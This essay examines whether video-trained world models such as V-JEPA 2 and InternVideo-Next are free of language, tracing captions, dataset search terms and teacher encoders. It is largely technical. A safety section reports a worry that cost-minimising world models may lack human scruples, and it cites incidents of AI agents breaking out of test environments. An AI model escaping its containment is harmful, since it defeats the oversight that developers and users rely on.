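# Are video-trained world models free of human language and culture?

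## What video-trained world models are, and what "free of language" could mean

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts how a scene or an environment will change, often given an action. Programmers can write down the rules of chess but not how every cup on a crowded table will tip, so a robot that has to lift one must learn to predict this from examples. Video is a plentiful source of examples, and several laboratories now train world models mostly on it. People often call these models language-free, in contrast to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text.

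The idea is older than the current interest in it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, trace it to a control system that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They write the general form as

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a summary of the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken, $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $r_t$ is a reward, if the task has one, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model. Given the situation and the action, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. An observation could be a video frame, the angle of a robot's elbow or a sentence. The survey has separate categories for visual-only and language-only world models, so a model can be called a world model whether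 or not it involves language.

### How a model learns from video

A training program might start with a short clip of a ball rolling behind a box. It hides part of the clip, either the last seconds or patches scattered through it, and gives the rest to a neural network, which predicts the missing part. The program measures how far the prediction is from the real footage and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other clips, and over millions of rounds the predictions improve. They can improve only so far, though, unless the network has at least partly captured regularities such as the ball continuing to exist behind the box. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the video itself, so nobody has to write labels.

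The designer still has to choose what the network predicts. Pixels are the obvious choice. Suppose each frame has 10,000 pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and that the ball covers 100 of them and the leaves 4,000. If the leaves flicker at random, the best possible output for a leaf pixel is mid-grey, 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, or 1,000 for the whole tree. Putting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds only 200, from the 100 pixels where the ball is missing and the 100 where it should not be. The total error is therefore 1,000 if the network tracks the ball perfectly and 1,200 if it loses it, and most of that comes from leaves that nothing could predict. Modern video generators avoid the grey blur by producing one plausible arrangement of leaves instead of the average, but they still have to draw the leaves.

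Latent prediction means predicting a compressed internal description of missing or future video instead of its pixels. An encoder network turns the visible part of the clip into a list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to predict the description of the withheld part. In the example, the description might include the ball's position and speed and the presence of a windblown tree, but not the individual leaves. Most of the error then comes from misplacing the ball. However, if the encoder turned every clip into the same list of zeros, the predictions would be perfect but useless. A common way to prevent this is to compute the target description with a copy of the encoder that is updated slowly and that the error signal cannot alter directly.

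The best-known family of such models is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). When Meta announced an early video version, *V-JEPA*, in 2024, it supported the approach by noting that people learn much of what they know about the world by observation, especially early in life. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video.

Latent prediction makes it harder to say what a model learned from its footage, because the encoder may discard visible details. For example, a shop sign that stays still through a clip is easy to predict as a patch of coloured shapes, whether or not the encoder's representation contains any information about what the sign spells.

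### From prediction to action

To make a network that fills in missing video useful to a robot, engineers usually train it further on recordings that pair frames with motor commands, so that it predicts the next state given a command. A planner, which is a procedure for choosing actions, can then try out actions in this world model and pick the one with the best predicted result. An engineer might give the planner a photograph of the cup on its shelf as the goal. The planner runs many candidate sequences of movements through the world model, compares each predicted end state with the encoder's description of the photograph, and sends the robot the sequence with the closest match.

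A policy, by contrast, maps a situation directly to an action, with no search in between. Policies can also be trained on video. *Runway*, an essay Germanidis co-wrote with a newsletter sponsored by the video company Runway, presents Praxis-1, a robot-control model that Runway pretrained on video and that robot developers can train further for their own machines. The difference between a policy and a planner affects where human habits could enter. A policy trained on people's demonstrations can pick up their manner as well as their movements, while a planner chooses actions using a cost function that somebody has to specify.

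### Who proposes a successor to language models

Yann LeCun is the most prominent advocate of world models as the next step after language models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Part of his case is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His co-founder Pascale Fung argued in a July 2026 keynote, published in Chinese as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, that language models learn about the world second-hand, from descriptions of it.

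AMI Labs says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language." The company describes models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, leave out unpredictable details and predict in the space of those representations, an approach called latent prediction. A system would then use such a model to plan its actions "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun told an interviewer that this is AI for the physical world and so not about language. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that remark and LeCun's expectation that world models will gradually overtake language models.

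As of late 2026, this is a research programme without a product. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that Michael Rabbat, another co-founder, said in September that AMI was still at the research stage and planned no public announcements about products or dates. LeCun said in June that human-level systems would not arrive next year. Research on the architecture is still moving quickly. On 5 October, French Tech Journal (2026) logged a paper and code for a model called H-JEPA and the launch of RoboJEPA, a project that scaled JEPA predictors to 8 billion parameters across several kinds of robot and found that planning performance tracks the computing power used for training.

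LeCun calls "world model" a buzzword and reserves the term for something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", in a podcast remark quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A video generator can produce good-looking footage without meeting that standard. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated dog that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, because the generator produced what looked plausible next and kept no stable record of the scene. Fung accepts generators such as Nvidia's Cosmos and Google DeepMind's Genie as world models, but places them in a rival school, which holds that a system must be able to generate every pixel to understand the world. Her own school tries to get causes right without generating every pixel.

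Other developers use the term for systems that openly use language. World Labs pretrained its world model *Atlas* (2026) from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. JEPA models can use language too. In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter vision-language model built on the JEPA architecture, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes.

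A future built on world models could still include language models. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that a language model could serve as the interface to an underlying world model. LeCun also advises Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared open model that people could adapt to their own language, culture and value system. So a "successor" to language models can mean a replacement for them or a new component used beside them. The safety worry is much greater for a replacement.

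### The safety worry

Language models owe much of their character to imitation pretraining, which trains a model to reproduce what people wrote or did, so that its default outputs resemble theirs. Given the first half of a letter of apology, such a model continues it much as a person would. Developers refine the model afterwards, but its defaults already reflect human conventions about promises, requests and excuses, as well as human bad habits. Some safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, fear that a more capable successor would lack this starting point. If a system learned only to predict scenes and chose its actions by minimising a cost, its training would not have made human conduct its default. It might be very effective and have nothing resembling ordinary human scruples unless someone managed to build them in.

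LeCun does not share the fear. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments came from bad system design and were "totally preventable". His answer addresses containment but leaves the question about defaults open. His own forecasts make that question harder to dismiss. At a Paris lecture in September 2026, he accepted that superhuman intelligence will probably emerge, though not within three years, and maintained that language models are not a viable path to it. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) inferred that the systems to worry about are then the world models he means to build.

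### Four questions inside one word

The worry leans on the description "language-free", and that description runs together four questions with separate answers.

1. Did the developers use language as a training signal?
2. Did anyone use language to choose the footage?
3. Do the recordings contain language or culture?
4. Did the model learn any of it?

The question about the training signal is whether the model was trained with language supervision, which includes captions, transcripts, labels, or another model already trained on them. A model can be trained without any of these. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that visual representations trained without language now match language-supervised ones, so developers no longer lose much by leaving the captions out.

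Language can influence which footage a model is trained on even if no words reach the network, as when a team collects clips by searching for "how to fold a shirt". Footage without captions can still be full of language, since people in it talk and walk past signs. It also contains culture, meaning the customs, roles, artefacts, stories and conventions that people learn from one another. Even a silent video of a child blowing out candles on a cake contains a good deal of culture.

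People most often mistake the other three questions for the question of whether the model learned any of this. A trained system can ignore a signal in its training data even when that signal is perfectly informative. Xie and Alanwar show this with robot policies that receive both camera images and a written instruction. Where only the instruction identified the task, one policy completed the instructed task on 97% of trials. In scenes whose layout already identified the task, the same architecture completed the instructed task on 0%, because the instruction added no information and training produced a policy that disregarded it. When the researchers instead added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, the policy never learned to use the tag, because the instruction was already enough to fit the data.

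The four answers lead to different conclusions about *OpenWAM*, a robot-learning framework hosted at Stanford University. Before teaching the system any actions, its developers trained a video model on about 3.34 million trajectories and recordings, totaling 14,640 hours, of robots and people handling things. This stage used only video, without action labels or readings from the robots' joints, so a reader could fairly call it language-free. But the developers started from Wan2.2-5B, a model trained on captioned video to generate clips from written prompts, so the weights already reflected language supervision.

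It is less clear whether the selection of the data was free of language. The developers assembled existing collections, such as Open X-Embodiment with 1.3 million trajectories, so they did not need to search the web with words. But the people who record robot demonstrations usually begin with a task that someone has put into words. Footage of hands and grippers at work probably contains far less speech and writing than web video does, but the bowls, drawers and cloths in it are cultural artefacts, arranged the way some group of people arranges them. An inventory of hours and datasets cannot show what the trained network has learned about any of this.

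### In what order to check a claim

The best way to judge such a claim is to start with documents and end with experiments, because reading takes little effort and can refute the strong form of the claim in an afternoon.

Checking whether a world model is free of language requires specifying the model and tracing every part of it to its origin. The usual sources of language are the initial weights, a borrowed vision encoder (the network that turns frames into numerical features for another model to use) and a late round of training on instructions. Captions anywhere in this history show that language supervision reached the model, but failing to find any is weaker evidence that it did not, because developers do not always describe the parts they inherited.

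Language can also affect how clips are chosen for the dataset, through search terms, titles, hashtags, or an automatic filter trained on labels. Evidence of this can show that language shaped the mix of scenes, but not that the model learned any words, because the model received only the selected video, such as a clip of a folded shirt, and not the query used to find it.

Someone then has to examine a random sample of the footage and count the speech, on-screen writing, cuts and recognisable customs in it. These counts give a rough upper limit on what the model could have learned from its recordings. The speech count matters only if the developers trained the network on the soundtrack. If they discarded it, only moving lips and gestures remain of the speech. Even a rich sample shows only what the model was exposed to, and the robot policies above are a reason not to infer from exposure what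 a model has learned.

To find out what the model learned, researchers use a probe, a small model trained on frozen features to test what information they hold. If a probe can tell from the features which word a sign displays, and the same probe fails on the features of an untrained network, then training put that information there. This does not show that the system uses the information. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the features may still hold the information in a form the probe is too simple to extract.

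The safety worry depends on the last check, which tests the part of the system that selects actions. An experimenter can hold the physical scene fixed, change only the relevant custom or instruction, and see whether the chosen action changes. This covers only the situations the experimenter thought to stage, but it can expose a gap that no probe would catch. For example, the features might distinguish a cup in use from an abandoned one, but a planner that minimizes only the distance to a photograph of a cleared table will take either.

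## Tracing where language enters the training process

Language can affect a video model by supervising its training or by influencing which footage people collect. To distinguish the two, one could in principle retrain the model on the same footage from the same random starting point, but change the accompanying words, for instance by shuffling captions between clips. If the resulting network is different, language supervised the training, whereas an identical network would mean the words mattered only for choosing the footage.

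The training objective shows why. Let $D(w)$ be the clips that people gathered with the help of some words $w$. A model that learns from the clips alone adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in D(w)} \ell(\theta;\, x)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on clip $x$. The words decide which clips enter the sum, but they appear nowhere in the error. With captions, the error becomes $\ell(\theta;\, x, w_x)$, where $w_x$ is the caption of clip $x$, and shuffling the captions changes it. In a less obvious case, the network learns to match the output $T(x)$ of an existing network, usually called a teacher. The error $\ell(\theta;\, x, T(x))$ contains no words. But if the teacher learned from captions, different captions would have produced a different teacher and therefore different targets.

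### What to look for in a paper

World-model papers often list their source datasets without explaining how the videos were found, so the reader also has to check the dataset papers for search terms, action lists, task names and minimum word counts. Filtering is usually described in an appendix, under a heading such as "curation" or "retrieval". A filter that compares pictures only with other pictures still depends on words if people chose the reference pictures by their labels.

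The terms that reveal captioning are "transcript", "subtitles", "narration" and "ASR" (automatic speech recognition). A method described as "self-supervised" or "label-free" may still use any of these. For example, *MERLOT* (Zellers, Lu et al., 2021) calls its method "entirely label-free, self-supervised". Its model was trained without hand-written labels, but it learned from words by matching video frames to transcribed speech.

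Language is easiest to miss in the vision encoder. Terms such as "initialised from", "distillation", "teacher" and "semantic prior" mean that another network shaped the encoder, so tracing language requires checking what that network learned from. Two common examples, CLIP and SigLIP, learned by matching images with captions. A paper may accurately call either one an image model without mentioning the captions.

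A model that accepts written prompts almost always learned from text paired with video, and what it learned stays in its weights even when someone runs it with an empty prompt or only a starting image. Developers may also attach a language model after pretraining, in a step they call "alignment" (meaning matching two kinds of data) or "instruction tuning". It matters whether this step changed the encoder's weights and whether the system that acts uses the changed copy.

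The last stage is evaluation. Using labels only to test a finished network is consistent with the claim that it was trained without language. But developers also use test scores to decide when to stop training or which data to include, so the labels have some influence on the final network.

### How people found the footage for V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's training sources and reports how often training drew on each, which makes the model a good case to examine in full. The largest share of training samples, 31.8%, came from HowTo100M, a collection of tutorial videos. YT-Temporal-1B, a collection of general YouTube videos, supplied only 18.8%, although it has about 1.6 million hours of video before filtering, against 134,000 for HowTo100M. Another 18.8% came from Kinetics, a collection of short action clips, and 5.6% from Something-Something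 v2, in which people handle household objects. The remaining 25% were still images from ImageNet, repeated to make motionless clips.

Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built the *HowTo100M* dataset from task names on WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They kept 12 categories likely to involve physical objects and left out others, such as relationships. They also kept tasks with physical verbs like "make", "build" and "change" and discarded those with verbs like "be", "accept" and "feel". This left 23,611 tasks. For each, they searched YouTube for "how to" followed by the task name and took videos from the top 200 results, provided they had English subtitles and at least 100 words of narration. The word minimum suited their goal of training a model on the narration. V-JEPA 2 learned only from the frames, but silent tutorials had already been excluded from the collection.

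YT-Temporal-1B also comes partly from how-to searches, though indirectly. In *MERLOT Reserve*, Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022) built it without search terms, by opening videos from an earlier collection and following YouTube's recommendations to 2 million channels. But most of that earlier collection had been found by exploring outwards from the channels in one other dataset and in HowTo100M, which was built from how-to searches.

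Much of the filtering then relied on words in titles and speech. Software removed channels whose titles might not be in English. Crowdworkers rated 2,000 videos, partly on whether English speech described or added to the picture, and the team trained a language model to predict those ratings from five video titles at a time. The team used the predictions to drop some channels and decide how many videos to take from each of the others. Finally, a video needed a 30-second stretch with at least 50 spoken words and a transcript that was at least 80% likely to be English. This requirement would exclude a silent pottery demonstration, even if the video clearly showed the potter's hands.

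Between them, these two collections supplied just over half of V-JEPA 2's training samples, and both excluded videos without enough speech.

Kinetics took more steps to get from words to footage. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017), Kay, Carreira and colleagues compiled 400 action names and matched them against YouTube titles. To find a ten-second clip of the action within each video, they used image classifiers trained on Google Image Search results. The training pictures for "climbing tree", for example, were chosen by how people who searched for that phrase had responded to the results. Crowdworkers then watched each clip without sound, and at least three had to confirm that they saw the action. For a later version, described in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019), Carreira, Noland and colleagues also searched in French, Portuguese and Spanish.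 They credited the Spanish and Portuguese searches with raising Latin America's share of the clips from 3% to 8%. More than half the clips still came from North America, and 1% came from Africa.

The descriptions in the Something-Something dataset were written before the videos were filmed. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues gave crowdworkers templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and asked them to film themselves performing the action with objects of their choice (*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, 2017). The first version had 174 templates and 108,499 videos. The team contrasted this with the usual method of gathering pictures or videos online and then paying people to label them, citing ImageNet as an example.

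So people used words to collect every one of V-JEPA 2's sources.

### How the team filtered it and when they stopped

Assran and colleagues filtered YT-Temporal-1B again before using it. Software split the videos at cuts and dropped the shortest pieces, leaving 316 million scenes. The team ran the middle frame of each scene through DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and sorted the scenes into 1.5 million clusters by visual similarity. They then matched clips from four reference datasets to these clusters in the same way and kept only the clusters that received at least one clip. This left about 210,000 clusters, containing 115 million scenes.

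No words appear in this procedure, but they stand behind most of the reference clips. Two of the four datasets were Kinetics and Something-Something. Miech and colleagues note that the makers of a third, COIN, also took tasks from WikiHow and searched for them on YouTube. Only EPIC-Kitchens, which consists of unscripted cooking filmed from the cook's viewpoint, did not start from a list of phrases. The team also controlled how often training drew on each surviving cluster $c$:

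$$w_c = \sum_{d} w_d \, \frac{N_{d,c}}{N_d}$$

Here $N_{d,c}/N_d$ is the fraction of reference dataset $d$ that fell into the cluster, and $w_d$ is the weight the team gave that dataset: 0.7 for Kinetics, 0.125 each for Something-Something and COIN, and 0.05 for EPIC-Kitchens. A cluster that contains 2% of the Kinetics clips and none from the other reference datasets gets a weight of 0.014. If the 2% came from EPIC-Kitchens instead, the weight would be 0.001, and training would draw on the cluster a fourteenth as often. In this way, a phrase someone typed into an image search can make similar-looking scenes more frequent in the training of a model that never received the phrase.

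In a comparison on smaller models, the filtering raised average accuracy on recognition tests by 1.4 points. Part of that gain probably came from a closer match between the footage and the tests, because the tests also include Kinetics, Something-Something and COIN. The team kept the test videos out of the pool but saw its heavy weighting towards Kinetics reflected in the Kinetics scores.

The team also used labelled tests to decide when to end the main phase of training. They checked the model every 60,000 steps and stopped when scores on ImageNet, COIN and Something-Something levelled off. The longest run had about four possible stopping points, so the choice carried about two bits of information. The team also tuned the mixture of sources by hand, which added somewhat more, but the total is far too little to teach a vocabulary.

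### Why choosing footage with words does not teach the words

If Goyal and colleagues had written their templates in Finnish and the crowdworkers had filmed exactly the same videos, V-JEPA 2 would have ended up with the same weights. So it cannot have learned the word "dropping" from the templates.

The network can still learn from the selection of clips which events are common and which belong together. The templates for "Holding [something]" and "Poking a hole into [some substance]" produced 986 and 77 videos, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The ratio in ordinary life is far higher. Because training minimises the total error over all clips, events with more clips have more influence on what the network learns. The network is therefore trained on distinctions that somebody found worth a phrase, which probably makes it easier to attach the phrases later.

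Selection also removes material that matters for the safety question. Carreira and colleagues report that 92% of candidate clips for busking showed the action, since a busker is busking at almost any moment of the video and people put the word in the title. For opening a letter the figure was 0.19%, because the act is over in seconds. Few actions with such low yields made it into the dataset, and the low-yield actions include comforting, contemplating and whispering. HowTo100M lost much of the same material when its makers dropped relationships and verbs like "feel". General YouTube video makes up for some of this, since Zellers and colleagues estimated from titles that a fifth of their candidate videos showed people chatting. But V-JEPA 2's second round of filtering favoured scenes that resemble action clips. The resulting footage is probably a better guide to how people handle objects than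 to how they treat each other.

### From pretraining to the robot

V-JEPA 2's pretraining passes the shuffled-caption test because it used no captions, and its targets came from a slowly updated copy of its own encoder rather than an outside teacher model.

The robot stage also uses no language as input. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. They call this video unlabelled because they ignored the records of what task each person was attempting and whether it succeeded, and used only the frames and the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. As with OpenWAM's recordings, language may still have influenced what people chose to record. At run time, the robot is given its goal as a photograph rather than a sentence.

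The same paper reports that V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about videos. To add this ability, the team connected the encoder to a language model and trained the combination on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. They kept the encoder frozen in some experiments and let the training change its weights in others. The robot used neither version. Its predictor uses the encoder as it was before any training with text, so the claim that V-JEPA 2 learned without language is true of the robot's system but not of the one that answers questions.

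The tests add words in a similar way. When V-JEPA 2 is shown a kitchen scene and the predicted next action is "wash sink", the phrase comes from a probe that was trained on labelled cooking videos and can choose only among 97 verbs and 300 nouns. The encoder supplies the visual features that make the right choice possible, which is evidence that it anticipates actions but not that it has words for them.

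### InternVideo-Next and its caption-trained teacher

*InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned from public, unlabelled videos "without video-text supervision", a phrase that could lead readers to group it with V-JEPA 2. The training videos include about 1.1 million from Kinetics, Something-Something and three other action datasets.

Training had two stages. In the first, the network reconstructed the pixels of hidden patches and, at the same time, learned to match what the team calls an image-level semantic prior. That prior comes from SigLIP. For each video $X$, a frozen copy of SigLIP processed the complete frames while the new encoder $E$ saw only the visible patches $X_{\text{vis}}$, and training minimised

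$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = -\cos\big(E(X_{\text{vis}}),\ \text{SigLIP}(X)_{\text{vis}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction, so the loss trains the encoder to describe each patch as SigLIP would. The final version used SigLIP 2, which Assran and colleagues list among the leading encoders trained on images paired with text. Wang and colleagues say they made this choice because captions of images are plentiful and describe their pictures well, while captions of videos are noisy and sparse. The answer to the audit question is yes, because the teacher learned from captions and would have given the encoder different targets if those captions had been shuffled.

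Language entered the first stage in two more places. SigLIP's attention scores determined which patches to hide, and the predictor started from the last five layers of ModernBERT, a network trained on text. In the second stage, the encoder learned to predict how a frozen copy of the first-stage model represented hidden parts of a video. SigLIP influenced this stage only indirectly, through the targets and the starting weights.

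The team's own experiments indicate how much this contributed. The researchers repeated the first stage at small scale with different teachers and tested the frozen features with a simple classifier. The classifier identified 75.8% of Kinetics actions correctly with SigLIP as the teacher and 69.3% with DINOv2, which is trained without text. On Something-Something, where the answer depends more on motion, the scores were 36.9% and 31.5%. On a test of depth perception, they were 59.4 and 58.3. Starting the predictor from ModernBERT instead of random weights added another 1.6 points on Kinetics. SigLIP and DINOv2 also differ in their training images, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what the captions added. Still, the gap was largest for naming Kinetics actions and smallest for depth perception.

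The second stage added only about one point on Kinetics but raised the Something-Something score from 36.9% to 56.9%, without adding a new source of language. Most of what the model learned about motion therefore seems to come from predicting video. The description "without video-text supervision" is accurate because no video was paired with a caption, but InternVideo-Next is not language-free in the sense that matters for the safety argument.

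### Models that use captions openly

A text-to-video model is trained directly on language. It receives each training video with a caption. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers, and the video network learns to produce footage that fits them. If the captions were shuffled, the model would make videos unrelated to its prompts. Nvidia's Cosmos3 and the Wan models, one of which supplied OpenWAM's starting weights, both work from written prompts.

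Some developers now want more language in these models. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physis-Lang* that video generators break physical laws partly because ordinary captions describe what a scene looks like but not why things happen. They had an AI system write captions that state causes, physical principles and effects. The system checked the captions for errors and revised its own instructions until the captions stopped improving. They then fine-tuned Wan2.1 and Cosmos3 on 183,000 videos with the new captions.

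Their pipeline uses language at nearly every stage. The team used GPT-5.5, a language-capable model, to review the generators' failures and sort them into categories such as collisions or fluids, then searched a large video library for those categories using tags derived from captions. At run time, another model expands the user's prompt into a detailed physical description and adds a list of implausible events to avoid. On a benchmark that compares generated with real physical events, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3's score rose from 40.2 to 43.4, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 35.0. Language accounts for only part of that gain, because the fine-tuning added physics-rich videos as well as better captions.

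Language can also enter without changing the video encoder. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) connected language models to a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, which had learned from video without captions. Given clips that played at different speeds, a simple probe could read the relative speed from the encoder's features 87% of the time. A language model attached to the same encoder and trained on the usual captions and questions answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The information reached the language model, but captions rarely mention speed, so training had not taught the model to use it.

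Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding questions whose answers depend only on how a clip changes. For instance, a clip shows someone opening a rice cooker when played forwards and closing it when played backwards, with the same objects in view both times. With these questions added, accuracy on the speed test rose to 93%. The same method with SigLIP as the encoder reached only 35% at the same point in training and 56% by the end.

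In an audit, if a video model with a language model attached fails to answer a question, its encoder may still contain the answer. The comparison with SigLIP also suggests that a caption-trained teacher mainly passes on what captions mention. This fits the results in InternVideo-Next, where SigLIP helped most with naming actions and the later video prediction supplied most of the motion information.

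The table sets the models against the stages of the audit. The column for Wan2.1 and Cosmos3 describes them after the Physis-Lang fine-tuning.

| Stage | V-JEPA 2 (robot version) | InternVideo-Next | Wan2.1 and Cosmos3 | V-JEPA-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding videos | Search phrases, task names, filming templates | Action datasets, including Kinetics and Something-Something | Existing physics collection, plus a search by physics category | Public caption, question and action datasets |
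| Filtering | Speech minimums; resemblance to clips chosen with words | Removal of duplicates | Tags derived from captions | Fixed share for each source; answers balanced within the added questions |
| Captions in training | None | None for videos; the teacher learned from image captions | Yes, rewritten to explain causes | Yes, with questions and answers |
| Vision encoder or starting weights | Own encoder, no outside teacher | SigLIP 2 as teacher; predictor started from ModernBERT | Generators already trained with text | Frozen V-JEPA 2.1, trained without captions |
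| Prompts | None; goals are photographs | None in pretraining | Written prompts, expanded by another model | Written questions |
| Language model added afterwards | No; only in the separate question-answering version | Only for later tests | Yes, to expand prompts | Yes, and trained in full |
| Evaluation | Robot trials; labelled tests decided when pretraining stopped | Labelled actions, depth, tracking, retrieval by text | Physical plausibility of generated video | Questions about videos |

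## Measuring the speech in video and what a model can learn from it

V-JEPA 2 did not receive the speech in its tutorial videos as audio, so the first thing to check about any video model is whether it takes audio input.

Many visual world models receive no speech. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes BabyZWM, a model trained on 868 hours of video from head cameras on 34 young children. Each training example was a pair of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The network received the first frame and a tenth of the second frame, and learned to reconstruct the rest. Its training did not use the parents' speech.

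Google's Veo 3.1, by contrast, generates dialogue with its video, which requires training on sound as well as images. Zellers and colleagues trained MERLOT Reserve on frames, audio and transcripts together, using YT-Temporal-1B. Both models also learned from text, so their abilities do not show what a model can learn from sound alone.

Without the soundtrack, a model can still see lips and gestures, but it can learn very little about speech from lips. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a word takes 400 milliseconds on average, so a pair of BabyZWM's frames shows a speaker's mouth at two moments within about one word. Longer clips would help, but "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost identical on the lips. Gestures are easier to learn from. If one person points and another turns to look, both movements are visible, and a model that uses the first to predict the second will make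 smaller errors. Subtitles in the picture can also expose a model to words without sound.

### How much online video contains speech

For models that do receive sound, the next thing to measure is how much of it is speech. YouTube's search results and recommendations favour popular videos, which are a small and unusual part of the site. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) avoided this bias in *Dialing for Videos* by trying random video addresses until they found about 10,000 that existed. They then watched and coded a smaller group by hand. According to a summary of the paper on societas.online, that group contained 1,000 videos, of which 96.8% had sound and 53.8% had spoken language. With a sample of that size, the margin of error for the speech figure is about three percentage points either way.

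Much of the rest is music and video games. The coders judged 40.5% of the videos to be entirely or almost entirely music, often played over game footage or a slide show. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023), a blog post by the research group, reports that nearly 30% of the hand-coded videos were about video games, and that some of these were gameplay clips with no apparent narration.

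A model trained on whole videos learns from hours of footage, though, and a share of videos can differ greatly from a share of hours because so many videos are short. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that 40% of English-language videos on YouTube last a minute or less, while the average is 635 seconds. Even if all those short videos ran for the full minute, they would make up less than 4% of the playing time. Nearly all the hours are in the longer videos, which the hand-coded figure does not separate out.

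Rossetto (2022), in *You were saying?*, directly measured how much time speech takes up in a collection of Vimeo videos meant to represent web video in general. Rossetto added up the stretches with words in transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and found that they covered 68.95% of the playing time. This is probably somewhat high for the web as a whole, because the collection leaves out music videos and Whisper sometimes produces words from noise. Rossetto removed the most obvious errors, such as fragments shorter than half a second, but singing over music could still count as speech.

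Other ways of counting give very different figures. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015), a collection of videos of events, reports spoken or sung language in about 96% of the videos its annotators reviewed. A single shout puts a video in that group, so these videos may still contain long stretches without speech. Counting captions would instead underestimate speech, since more than half of YouTube's videos have no caption data (Zuckerman and McGrady, *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, 2026).

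Automatic language detection does not settle the question either. In the 2023 sample, the software ranked Welsh as the fourth most common language on YouTube and Latin as the sixth, which the researchers did not believe. For the 2025 comparison, they ran Whisper instead, on 246,381 random videos. It labelled 92,851 of them English, but only 36% of those labels passed a confidence threshold that the team had set by having English speakers check examples. The team also did not distinguish singing from talking.

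A reasonable working estimate is that random web video contains speech for half to two-thirds of its playing time, but a particular training set can fall well outside that range. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) warn in *TubeStats and TokStats* that samples built from keyword searches contain too much popular material. A set of clips of hands moving objects may contain hardly any talk. An auditor with access to the footage would do better to transcribe a few hundred randomly chosen minutes of it than to rely on a figure from YouTube.

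### From hours to words

Once the speech share is known, the number of spoken words follows from

$$W = H \times s \times 60r$$

where $H$ is the number of hours, $s$ is the share of the time that contains speech and $r$ is the number of words a minute. A million hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute comes to 9 billion words. If only half the footage has speech, the total is 4.5 billion.

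The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. By that estimate, 4.5 billion words is at least 45 times what a child hears by that age. It is still very little compared with the training data of a large language model. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 6,000 times as many as the 4.5 billion.

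| Material | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|
| A child's exposure by age 13 | Under 100 million |
| English part of YODAS v3, if speech is continuous | 150 million |
| A million hours of video, half with speech | 4.5 billion |
| A million hours, 69% with speech | 6.2 billion |
| A million hours of continuous speech | 9 billion |
| All public YouTube in mid-2024, half with speech | 10 trillion |
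| Qwen3's training text | 27 trillion |

The YouTube row comes from Zuckerman and McGrady's estimate that the site held more than 2.3 billion hours of public video in mid-2024. Half of those hours, at 150 spoken words a minute, would contain about 10 trillion words, more than a third of the size of Qwen3's training text. The speech in the world's video is therefore comparable in size to a language model's training text, although no published world model has trained on anything close to all of it.

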